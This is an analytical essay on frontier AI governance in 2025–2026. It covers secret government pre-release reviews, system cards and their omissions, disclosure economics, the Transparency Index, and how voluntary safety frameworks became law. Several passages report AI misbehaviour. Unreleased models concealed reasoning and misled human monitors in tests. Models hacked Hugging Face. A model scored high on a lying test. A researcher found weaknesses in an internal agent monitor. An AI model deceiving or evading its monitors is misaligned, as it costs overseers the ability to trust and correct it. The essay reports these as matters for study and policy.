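Little public evidence shows how much the June reviews achieved. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 after exchanges with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. He had little to gain from speaking less favorably about officials who would see his next model.

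The argument for early review is strongest for models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because publication can't be reversed. But the August framework covers only closed models, according to sources who spoke to Axios, and a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did in June. A framework designed mainly around irreversible risk would have started with open models. Early review of closed models can still prevent harm before a withdrawal, and the most capable models are closed for now.

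Mowshowitz and others pointed out in June that review delays a model's release without slowing the developer's work on the next one. The public would be using older models while the developer's staff had newer ones. The August framework may change this somewhat because, according to Axios, developers must limit their employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Companies that use their best models for their own research would lose some of that help for a month. They can reduce the loss by submitting a model late in development, which officials reportedly encouraged them to do.

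### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House met its deadline at the start of August but would not say what the framework contained. The June order had classified the test of hacking ability and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

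Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before officials presented the final version to a wider group of companies at staff-level meetings on 4 August. Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. But Axios reported that they could not scan or photograph the document, so even they have had to work largely from memory. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

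De Mooy distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits and accountability, from a "reservation of discretion" that depends on relationships and often on politics. She proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. Few of these questions had public answers when the framework was finished.

| De Mooy's question | What outsiders knew |
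|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | It must be closed, state of the art and a national security risk; the last two terms have no clear definition |
| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days, with no published rule on when the clock starts or what happens when it runs out |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had it in early August, with no published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No published route of appeal |
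| What will the public learn? | Little; the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments |

She wants developers to be free to release a model when the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Officials could still stop a release under such a rule, but not by failing to reply.

Other critics think the government had already created a licensing system without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called it "informal" licensing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies they were in conflict with. Anthropic was already in one such conflict, having sued over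 the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The request to OpenAI suggests the June restrictions weren't aimed only at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that officials treated the two companies equally, which outsiders can't check without published criteria.

The best reason for secrecy is that a developer or a foreign government could learn too much from the tests, or a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. De Mooy replies that the government has long published the key lengths that trigger export controls on encryption while keeping its methods of assessment secret. The comparison only partly works, because a company can choose a key length before it writes any software but can't know how good a model will be at hacking until it has trained and tested it. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers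 know when to expect a review, followed by classified tests. Her other demands are harder to reject, because a time limit or a right of appeal wouldn't help an attacker learn how the tests work.

Secrecy also affects whether the framework can become a norm. When OpenAI published the terms for its outside assessors in November, critics could compare them with Anthropic's and complain about what was missing, but they cannot do that with a framework they haven't read. Even the participating companies have to rely on what happened to earlier models, which gives the first few cases more influence than they would have under a written procedure. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication, partly because the largest firms had seen rules that others had not. The framework was still unpublished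 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Several bills in Congress would put parts of the process into law.

### The releases of autumn 2026

GPT-6 Astra was the first important test of whether the June procedure would be repeated. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model, and slowed its development until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This time the company acted first, whereas in June it had accepted a restriction that the government proposed.

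OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delay to the company's own safety concerns. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks to make its training systems more secure, and it held back some larger training runs for longer. Astra was also the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking under its Preparedness Framework, a rating that requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI therefore limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first.

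*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted Astra to the government before releasing it on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the company had completed its "standard testing process" with the government and praised the partnership. When they asked what the process was, he declined to explain, saying he did not want to misstate its "nuances". The seven safety points that open the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do not mention the government's review.

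In June, OpenAI called its arrangement with the government a short-term step, but Brockman's word "standard" suggests that the company now expects review to be routine. Astra was a weak test of that expectation, because OpenAI had already held the model back for its own reasons. The initial release went to selected business customers, including members of its cybersecurity programme, and a spokesperson said that starting small would also give the company time to add computing capacity. OpenAI gave up less by cooperating than it had with GPT-5.6, which it was ready to sell when the government intervened.

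Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the company spent longer on testing than before and used new kinds of evaluation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers. The list doesn't show whether American agencies also tested the models. Anthropic's June promise of early government access seems to apply, since the company calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity.

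The restrictions on foreign users, the most drastic part of the June intervention, lapsed within five months. When Mythos 5 first returned, only approved American organisations could use it, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted firms in the United States and abroad. Government testing before release, however, had by then become routine enough for OpenAI to call it standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 also came out in the autumn, and they show how hard it is to count how often a secret procedure has been repeated. If a developer does not mention a review, the model may have fallen below the classified threshold, the developer may have declined to take part, or the developer may have gone through the full 30 days and chosen not to disclose it.

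## Reports published with each model, and what companies leave out

When a developer leaves something out of the report on a new model, readers have to guess why. They notice the omission only because they expect a report, and that expectation is fairly new. In 2018, machine learning had no standard way to document a finished model. By 2025, journalists were writing stories about models released without a system card.

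### From a two-page card to a long report

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers publish a one- or two-page "model card" with every model they release. Companies had been selling face recognition systems that made more mistakes on some people than on others, and nobody noticed until the systems were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators then documented higher error rates for darker-skinned women. A single accuracy figure can hide such a problem. If a system is right 98% of the time for 90% of its users and 70% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is still about 95%.

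The proposed card therefore broke results down by group. Its nine sections also covered who built the model, its purpose, how the developer had tested it and on what data, and any ethical concerns. The card listed unsuitable uses, an idea inspired by warning labels on food and toys.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" accepted that a description of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and it did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. Mitchell and colleagues expected companies to take part because cards would help customers choose, and because customers could compare models once every company published a card. Matching formats had the same benefit in the earlier game about safety reports.

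Frontier developers kept the practice of publishing a report with a model but changed most of what the report contains. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 described tests by outside experts whom the company had begun recruiting seven months earlier, as the blogger miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Other companies now publish similar documents under various names. Google DeepMind splits the material between a model card and a report on its safety framework, and Meta published a "Safety & Preparedness Report" for its Muse Spark model.

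| | 2018 proposal | Frontier developers' reports, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two pages | Biological and chemical tests alone fill 16 pages of the Claude Opus 4 card |
| Main concern | Errors that fall more heavily on some groups | Help with weapons or hacking, and models that escape control |
| Standard for judging results | Other groups' results | Danger thresholds in the developer's own safety framework |
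| Size and design of the model | Belongs in the first section | Often missing |
| Training data | Described where possible | Mostly missing |

Developers have also converged on particular tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the companies' reports. Anthropic and Google both gave numerical results on biological and chemical weapons, compared them with results from people or other AI models, and classified the model under their safety frameworks. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a test of practical virology, created by the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, that combines text and images. A later edition of the Institute's comparison lists what appears to be the same test in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.

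Copying is one explanation for the overlap, but developers might also choose the same test because few organisations can design one.

Longer reports are not always easier to use. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi argues that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Samadi compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and found that readers could only partly trace the companies' decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz needed several posts to review the report for Claude Mythos Preview. Free Systems has turned the reports into trading cards on its website *Model Cards* so people can compare models and look for gaps in the safety evidence.

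Reports can also change after publication. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card six days after the model's release, adding that not observing failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. The change log makes the revision easy to find, but customers who decided whether to use the model in its first few days had read a version without that caveat.

### Late and missing cards

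Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model. Two weeks later, it still had not published a model card. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google made at a White House meeting in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Like the critics of OpenAI's outside assessments, they were holding a company to its own promises, which is weaker evidence of a norm.

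In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. This excuse implies that a frontier model should have a card. A weakness of the practice is that developers decide which of their own models count as frontier models.

The clearest test came in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described the system card as an industry-standard report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that AI labs customarily publish one, and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as examples. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's conduct "reckless", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both men worked for competitors of xAI, but Barak also credited four of OpenAI's other competitors, which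 makes his complaint look less like a commercial attack.

Barak's list also suggests that a company could meet the expectation with a report that omitted the dangers other developers worried about most. The Future of Life Institute had found no tests for biological or chemical dangers in DeepSeek's report on its R1 model.

xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a card existed or would appear. An excuse would have been better evidence of a norm. Nor is there much sign that the omission hurt the company. Six months later investors valued xAI at well over $200 billion, as the National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026) mentions. A valuation depends on many things, but a serious penalty should have been easier to see.

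By 2026, complaints were more often about what the cards contained. In May, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that divides the most serious risks into hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

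OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that policy has no assessment for loss of control. The Astra card has a section on alignment, which gives readers some relevant evidence, but it lacks the rating OpenAI had promised. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so for them the fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

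Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for leaving out certain details about contaminated training data that it used to disclose. It also faults a safeguard that makes the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. Simula found similar limits on transparency in OpenAI's and Google's system cards.

Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found safety results for 31, or 3.6%. Only nine had results at or before launch. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately and ignored general statements that a company had tested its models. It warned against using the figures to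 rank the companies or assuming that a model without published results had not been tested. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

Publishing a system card is more clearly a norm than restricting release. People at rival companies treated a system card as something xAI owed the public, and OpenAI gave a reason for skipping one. But developers complied less than the complaints suggest. Only four of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* tested risks before release and published the results at launch. Anthropic and OpenAI were among them, but Google, Meta and xAI were not. American developers now seem to expect each other to publish some report with a major model. They have not agreed on what it must contain, and they face very few consequences for leaving out an awkward result.

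### The unravelling argument

Economic theory gives a reason to be surprised that companies leave so much out. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a company that can prove its quality will usually do so, because customers will otherwise suspect the worst.

Suppose the quality of companies' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own quality, and customers pay according to their estimate of it. A company can publish proof or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every company stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 50. A company at 80 would then gain 30 by publishing, and every other company above 50 would also gain.

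Once they publish, only companies with a quality between 0 and 50 are still silent, so customers value a silent company at 25. Now every company above 25 wants to publish. The average of those left falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only a company with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, such as the profit a company loses when competitors learn from what it publishes. If the cost is 10, a company worth 80 keeps 70 after publishing. A company worth 55 would keep only 45, so it does better to stay silent and be valued at 50, the average for silent companies. At first, only companies worth more than 60 publish. The average of the rest then falls to 30, so those above 40 publish too, followed by those above 30 and then those above 25. The process stops at 20 instead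 of continuing to 0.

If every company below some cut-off *t* is silent, customers value a silent company at *t*/2. A company exactly at the cut-off gets *t* − *c* by publishing, where *c* is the cost of publishing, and *t*/2 by staying silent. The stopping point is where these are equal, at *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosure | Companies that stay silent | Value customers give a silent company |
|---|---|---|
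| 0 | None | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 10 |
| 20 | 40% | 20 |
| 35 | 70% | 35 |
| 50 | All | 50 |

As the cost of publishing rises, silence becomes less informative. With a cost of 35, a company with a quality of 65 would keep only 30 after publishing, so it stays silent and is valued at 35, like the other silent companies. Customers can't distinguish it from a company with a quality of 5. A company that publishes no report may therefore be a careful developer with valuable secrets or one that did hardly any testing.

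A norm leads more companies to disclose if people penalise silence itself. Suppose a silent company also loses *p* through criticism or lost business. The cut-off falls to 2(*c* − *p*), so with a cost of 35 and a penalty of 10, half the companies stay silent instead of 70%. A penalty as large as the cost restores full disclosure. The criticism of xAI would have had to cause large losses to make much difference to a company that thought its secrets were valuable.

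### Whether readers can check the claims

The argument's most important assumption is that readers can verify what a company publishes. If a developer with a quality of 20 can claim 80 as easily as one whose quality is 80, customers will ignore the claim and value both at 50. The careful developer then has no reason to pay for disclosure.

Readers can check very few safety claims. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 index adequately reported how much a model's training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate it. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability being tested. Only IBM published a risk test in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it.

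Outside testers can do some of the checking if developers give them enough access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around its safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, as Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

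Testers often have little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most tests of serious risks. In miclchen's list of the testing periods developers stated for recent models, the longest was apparently METR's three weeks with GPT-5. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and the AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. An AI model did much of the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. These periods may not be typical, because the list leaves out models whose developers gave no dates.

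In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the unflattering disclosure that Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The unravelling argument predicts this kind of candour, since readers who saw no mention of Apollo might have imagined something worse. But most readers would not have known that Apollo was involved, so Anthropic deserves more credit for mentioning it than the argument implies.

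A claim can also be believable because a lie would soon be exposed. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for the model's hacking abilities. He did so because Anthropic had demonstrated real software flaws, and because large technology companies were working with the model and would have noticed if the claims were false. This reasoning is much weaker for a claim that a model is safe, because a hidden fault may take months to appear. Assessors with access to a company's internal systems could help. Governments could too, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's approach, concludes that the state still has to strengthen its evaluation system.

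The theory makes other assumptions that fit AI developers poorly. Customers must know that the company has the information, but a company that publishes no test results may never have run the test. Customers must also notice the silence and draw a sceptical conclusion. If a quarter of them instead assume that a silent company is average, at 50, and the company's price reflects the average opinion, 20% of companies will stay silent even when disclosure costs nothing. The same share would stay silent if all customers were sceptical and disclosure cost 10.

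Quality must also lie on a single scale that customers care about. In a lawsuit against a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, xAI argued that consumers are far more interested in how well a product works. If that is true, customers won't think less of a company for saying nothing about its data.

### What the Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides a rough test of these ideas. Each year its researchers, mainly from Stanford, ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, and the company gets one point for each sufficient answer. In 2025 two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. Because every question has the same weight, a company gets as many points for publishing its terms of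 use as for testing a model's risks before release.

| Year | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other six |

The rise and fall of the average score is hard to interpret. Much of the 2024 increase came from information that companies first published in reports they wrote for the index. In 2025 fewer companies agreed to write these reports, and those that did scored about twice as high as the others. The researchers also raised their standards. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised.

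The details that individual companies stopped disclosing are better evidence of a real decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company disclosed that information in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The scores of all six companies that the index has covered every year rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Over the whole period, though, Amazon gained 27 points and Anthropic 10, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. A general retreat from openness cannot explain all of these changes.

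The scores by topic fit Verrecchia's theory better. Here are the shares of points that some companies earned in 2025:

| Topic | Average of all 13 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| How people use the model | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Computing power | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 100% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
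| Safeguards in the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Release process | 69% | 75% | 88% | 63% | 100% |

Companies say the least about topics where disclosure could cost them money. A list of training data may help copyright owners sue, and Anthropic had already settled a copyright lawsuit for $1.5 billion. Figures on computing power could help competitors work out how a company trains its models. By contrast, all 13 companies published terms of use, which can help them in court, and a log of changes, which their customers need.

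Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, which are good advertising, whereas reports of risks can invite lawsuits. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI earned a larger share of the points for risks than for capabilities. Their system cards may have made them more open about risks than commercial interest alone would explain, but each topic has only four or five questions, so one answer makes a large difference to the score.

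Companies give reasons that the theory would lead one to expect. Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 questions. Google named trade secrets and reverse engineering, and also the danger that someone might tamper with its training data. xAI told the California court that disclosure "hands competitors a roadmap". In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law*. The appeal court heard the case in November and had published no decision by the 28th, Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

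In earlier years, companies often left such questions blank. Their new explanations suggest they recognise an expectation to disclose, even while their scores are falling. But the explanations may be weak evidence of this, because the questionnaire prompts companies to explain and they can easily repeat a standard sentence about intellectual property 27 times.

IBM is harder to explain. It scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and earned every point on training data and computing power. It may have had less to lose by disclosing its methods, which were probably worth less to a rival than those behind a frontier model, since IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. The index's researchers note that the most secretive developers are those whose models are thought to have used the most computing power. But if the theory lets each company have a different amount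 to lose by disclosing, it can fit almost any pattern after the fact. The researchers attribute much of the variation to companies' choices.

Who a company sells to also seems to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average for those that serve both businesses and consumers. The two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, scored lowest. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests, and to buy elsewhere if it gets no answer.

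However, three of those four business suppliers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, do not compete at the frontier. The fourth, Amazon, scored 39, slightly less than Google's 41, although Google also sells to consumers. Five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same result on 85 of the 100 questions, possibly because they watch each other or have similar secrets to protect.

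Customers of the largest developers do not seem to penalize them much for withholding information. Anthropic scored zero on training data properties and computing power, yet the index describes it as one of the fastest-growing technology companies in history. If buyers interpret missing information as the theory assumes, they must have thought these topics unimportant or cared much more about what the model could do.

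### Models used only inside the company

Customers have even less influence over models that a company does not sell. They don't pay for such a model and may not know it exists, so they cannot penalize the company for not publishing a report on it. The unravelling argument therefore wouldn't apply, even if disclosure had no downside for the company.

Outsiders still have good reasons to want the information. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, including some models that had concealed their reasoning or given human monitors misleading explanations during tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, it makes little sense to wait until a model's public release to publish the first report on its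 risks.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what developers should disclose about any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. Other researchers consider only models that nobody outside the company can use, which would exclude a publicly available model helping to train its successor.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would report |
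|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and programming; how the model differs from public ones; the share of computing that goes to running internal models |
| Use | The tasks it does; how long it works without human direction; how many changes to the training process an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model; whether the model can fool the monitors |
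| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

California's confidential summaries cover risks from internal use, and the EU's code asks developers to describe how they use their models. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose.

Outside reviewers can find faults that a company has missed. David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Disclosure also carries risks. Details of a monitoring system could help a model or an attacker evade it, and figures on computing use could reveal a new training run long before the model's release. If a company announced that it was shifting much of its computing to internal research, competitors might speed up their own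 research.

Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that companies give the public a summary and let regulators or trusted outsiders see the sensitive details. A company could also publish some facts after a delay, or report computing power as a relative figure. These measures would reduce the harm to a company from disclosing, which in Verrecchia's model makes more companies willing to publish. They don't help when the audience doesn't know that something has been withheld. Charnock and colleagues hope that developers will want to reassure governments or look better than their rivals, but a company can also avoid awkward questions by never mentioning the AI model.

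The suggested timetable might help more. Developers would report test scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. Outsiders might not know about an update, but they could see when 90 days had passed without a report.

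## How voluntary safety frameworks became law

A frontier developer first published a safety framework in September 2023. Since January 2026, California has required every large developer to publish one and follow it. Legislators copied the form of the companies' frameworks but let the companies decide most of the contents.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It took the idea of numbered levels from American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A model's AI Safety Level, or ASL, depended on what the model could do, and each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human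 help.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if a model became too capable for the safeguards the company had ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind to be made public, but it was also a trial of an approach that outsiders had partly specified beforehand. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, was developing the general approach with the researcher Paul Christiano and gave Anthropic substantial advice. Anthropic deliberately left gaps in the policy. Nobody had yet built a model that would need ASL-4, so the company promised only to define that level before training an ASL-3 model.

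OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging both frameworks. The company has an interest in making this claim, but the order of events and the similarity of the documents support it.

Later in May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of these documents, and their dates suggest that the written promise did more to get companies to publish than Anthropic's example did. Naver and Magic published theirs within two months of the summit. The other seven companies (Meta,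 G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA) all published between 3 and 17 February 2025, the month of the signatories' deadline.

A deadline can also produce documents with little content. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's first draft consisted largely of placeholders, and that the company took another six months to replace it. Still, xAI evidently thought it had to publish something. Eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework by the end of 2025.

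METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Oversight inside or outside the company | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
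| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies promised safeguards, oversight and updates, which they do for commercial reasons anyway. Fewer named the conditions under which they would stop. The companies also differed widely in ways the counts don't show. xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others, while NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks in particular applications and gave less attention to catastrophes.

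### What three laws took from the frameworks

California's SB 53 made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contain much the same duty. According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 has also inspired a similar law in Illinois.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | A published framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The same | The same, with tiers of risk |
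| Main additions | A duty to follow the framework and to justify material changes within 30 days; incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours; an oversight office in the state's financial regulator | Measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached; a yearly review; a changelog |
| When it applies | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | The underlying duties in the AI Act began on 2 August 2025 |
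| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The code is the most specific of the three. A signatory must define at least one risk tier that its model has not yet reached, so it cannot plan only for the level of risk its current model poses.

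These laws solve some problems that imitation could not. A developer must now have a framework whatever its rivals do, and can't withdraw it when a competitor gains ground. A company that grows large enough must publish one even if it made no commitment at the Seoul summit. Breaking a published promise can now lead to a fine as well as criticism.

But the developer still decides what to promise. SB 53 requires a company to describe the thresholds it uses but doesn't set them. Nor does it specify which safeguards a dangerous model needs or when a company must stop training one. *Trust but Verify* defends this approach, arguing that companies have much of the technical expertise and that rules written too early could entrench ineffective policies. The state would trust companies to design their own practices, but it would check their claims and use the evidence to write better rules later.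 Using the law to learn what the rules should be is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but it depends on the state being able to check those claims.

### What developers can still do under the laws

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. On that account, the enforceable framework was vague and left Anthropic's detailed promises voluntary. OpenAI likewise keeps its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the older Preparedness Framework.

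Writing voluntary safety commitments into law can weaken them. When a company can be fined for breaking a commitment, its lawyers have a reason to make it promise less. Even a small fine can have this effect, because nobody gains anything by exposing the company to it.

Precise promises create a different problem, because a company can dispute whether they apply or later replace them. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. In June 2026, as Zhu's comparison shows, xAI replaced the number with a general criterion for acceptable risk and published no account of the revision.

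It is harder to show that a company has broken a vaguely worded commitment. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026, as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The same month, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material improvement. The company at first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model covered the update, then added that it had done further safety tests.

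Anthropic's policy has similar gaps. It required the company to publish a discussion of risk when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic published one on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, but some partners had already been using the model for weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke its rule. The policy never defined a public deployment, so nobody outside the company can settle the question. A regulator would face the same difficulty with any framework that leaves important terms undefined.

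### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had started the practice of adopting voluntary safety frameworks.

Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy replaced the general commitment with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That version allowed the chief executive and another senior official to approve quicker measures that gave the same assurance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still committed the company to pause training if a model in development became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not in place. If temporary measures failed, the company would withdraw a released model or delete its weights. A footnote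 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

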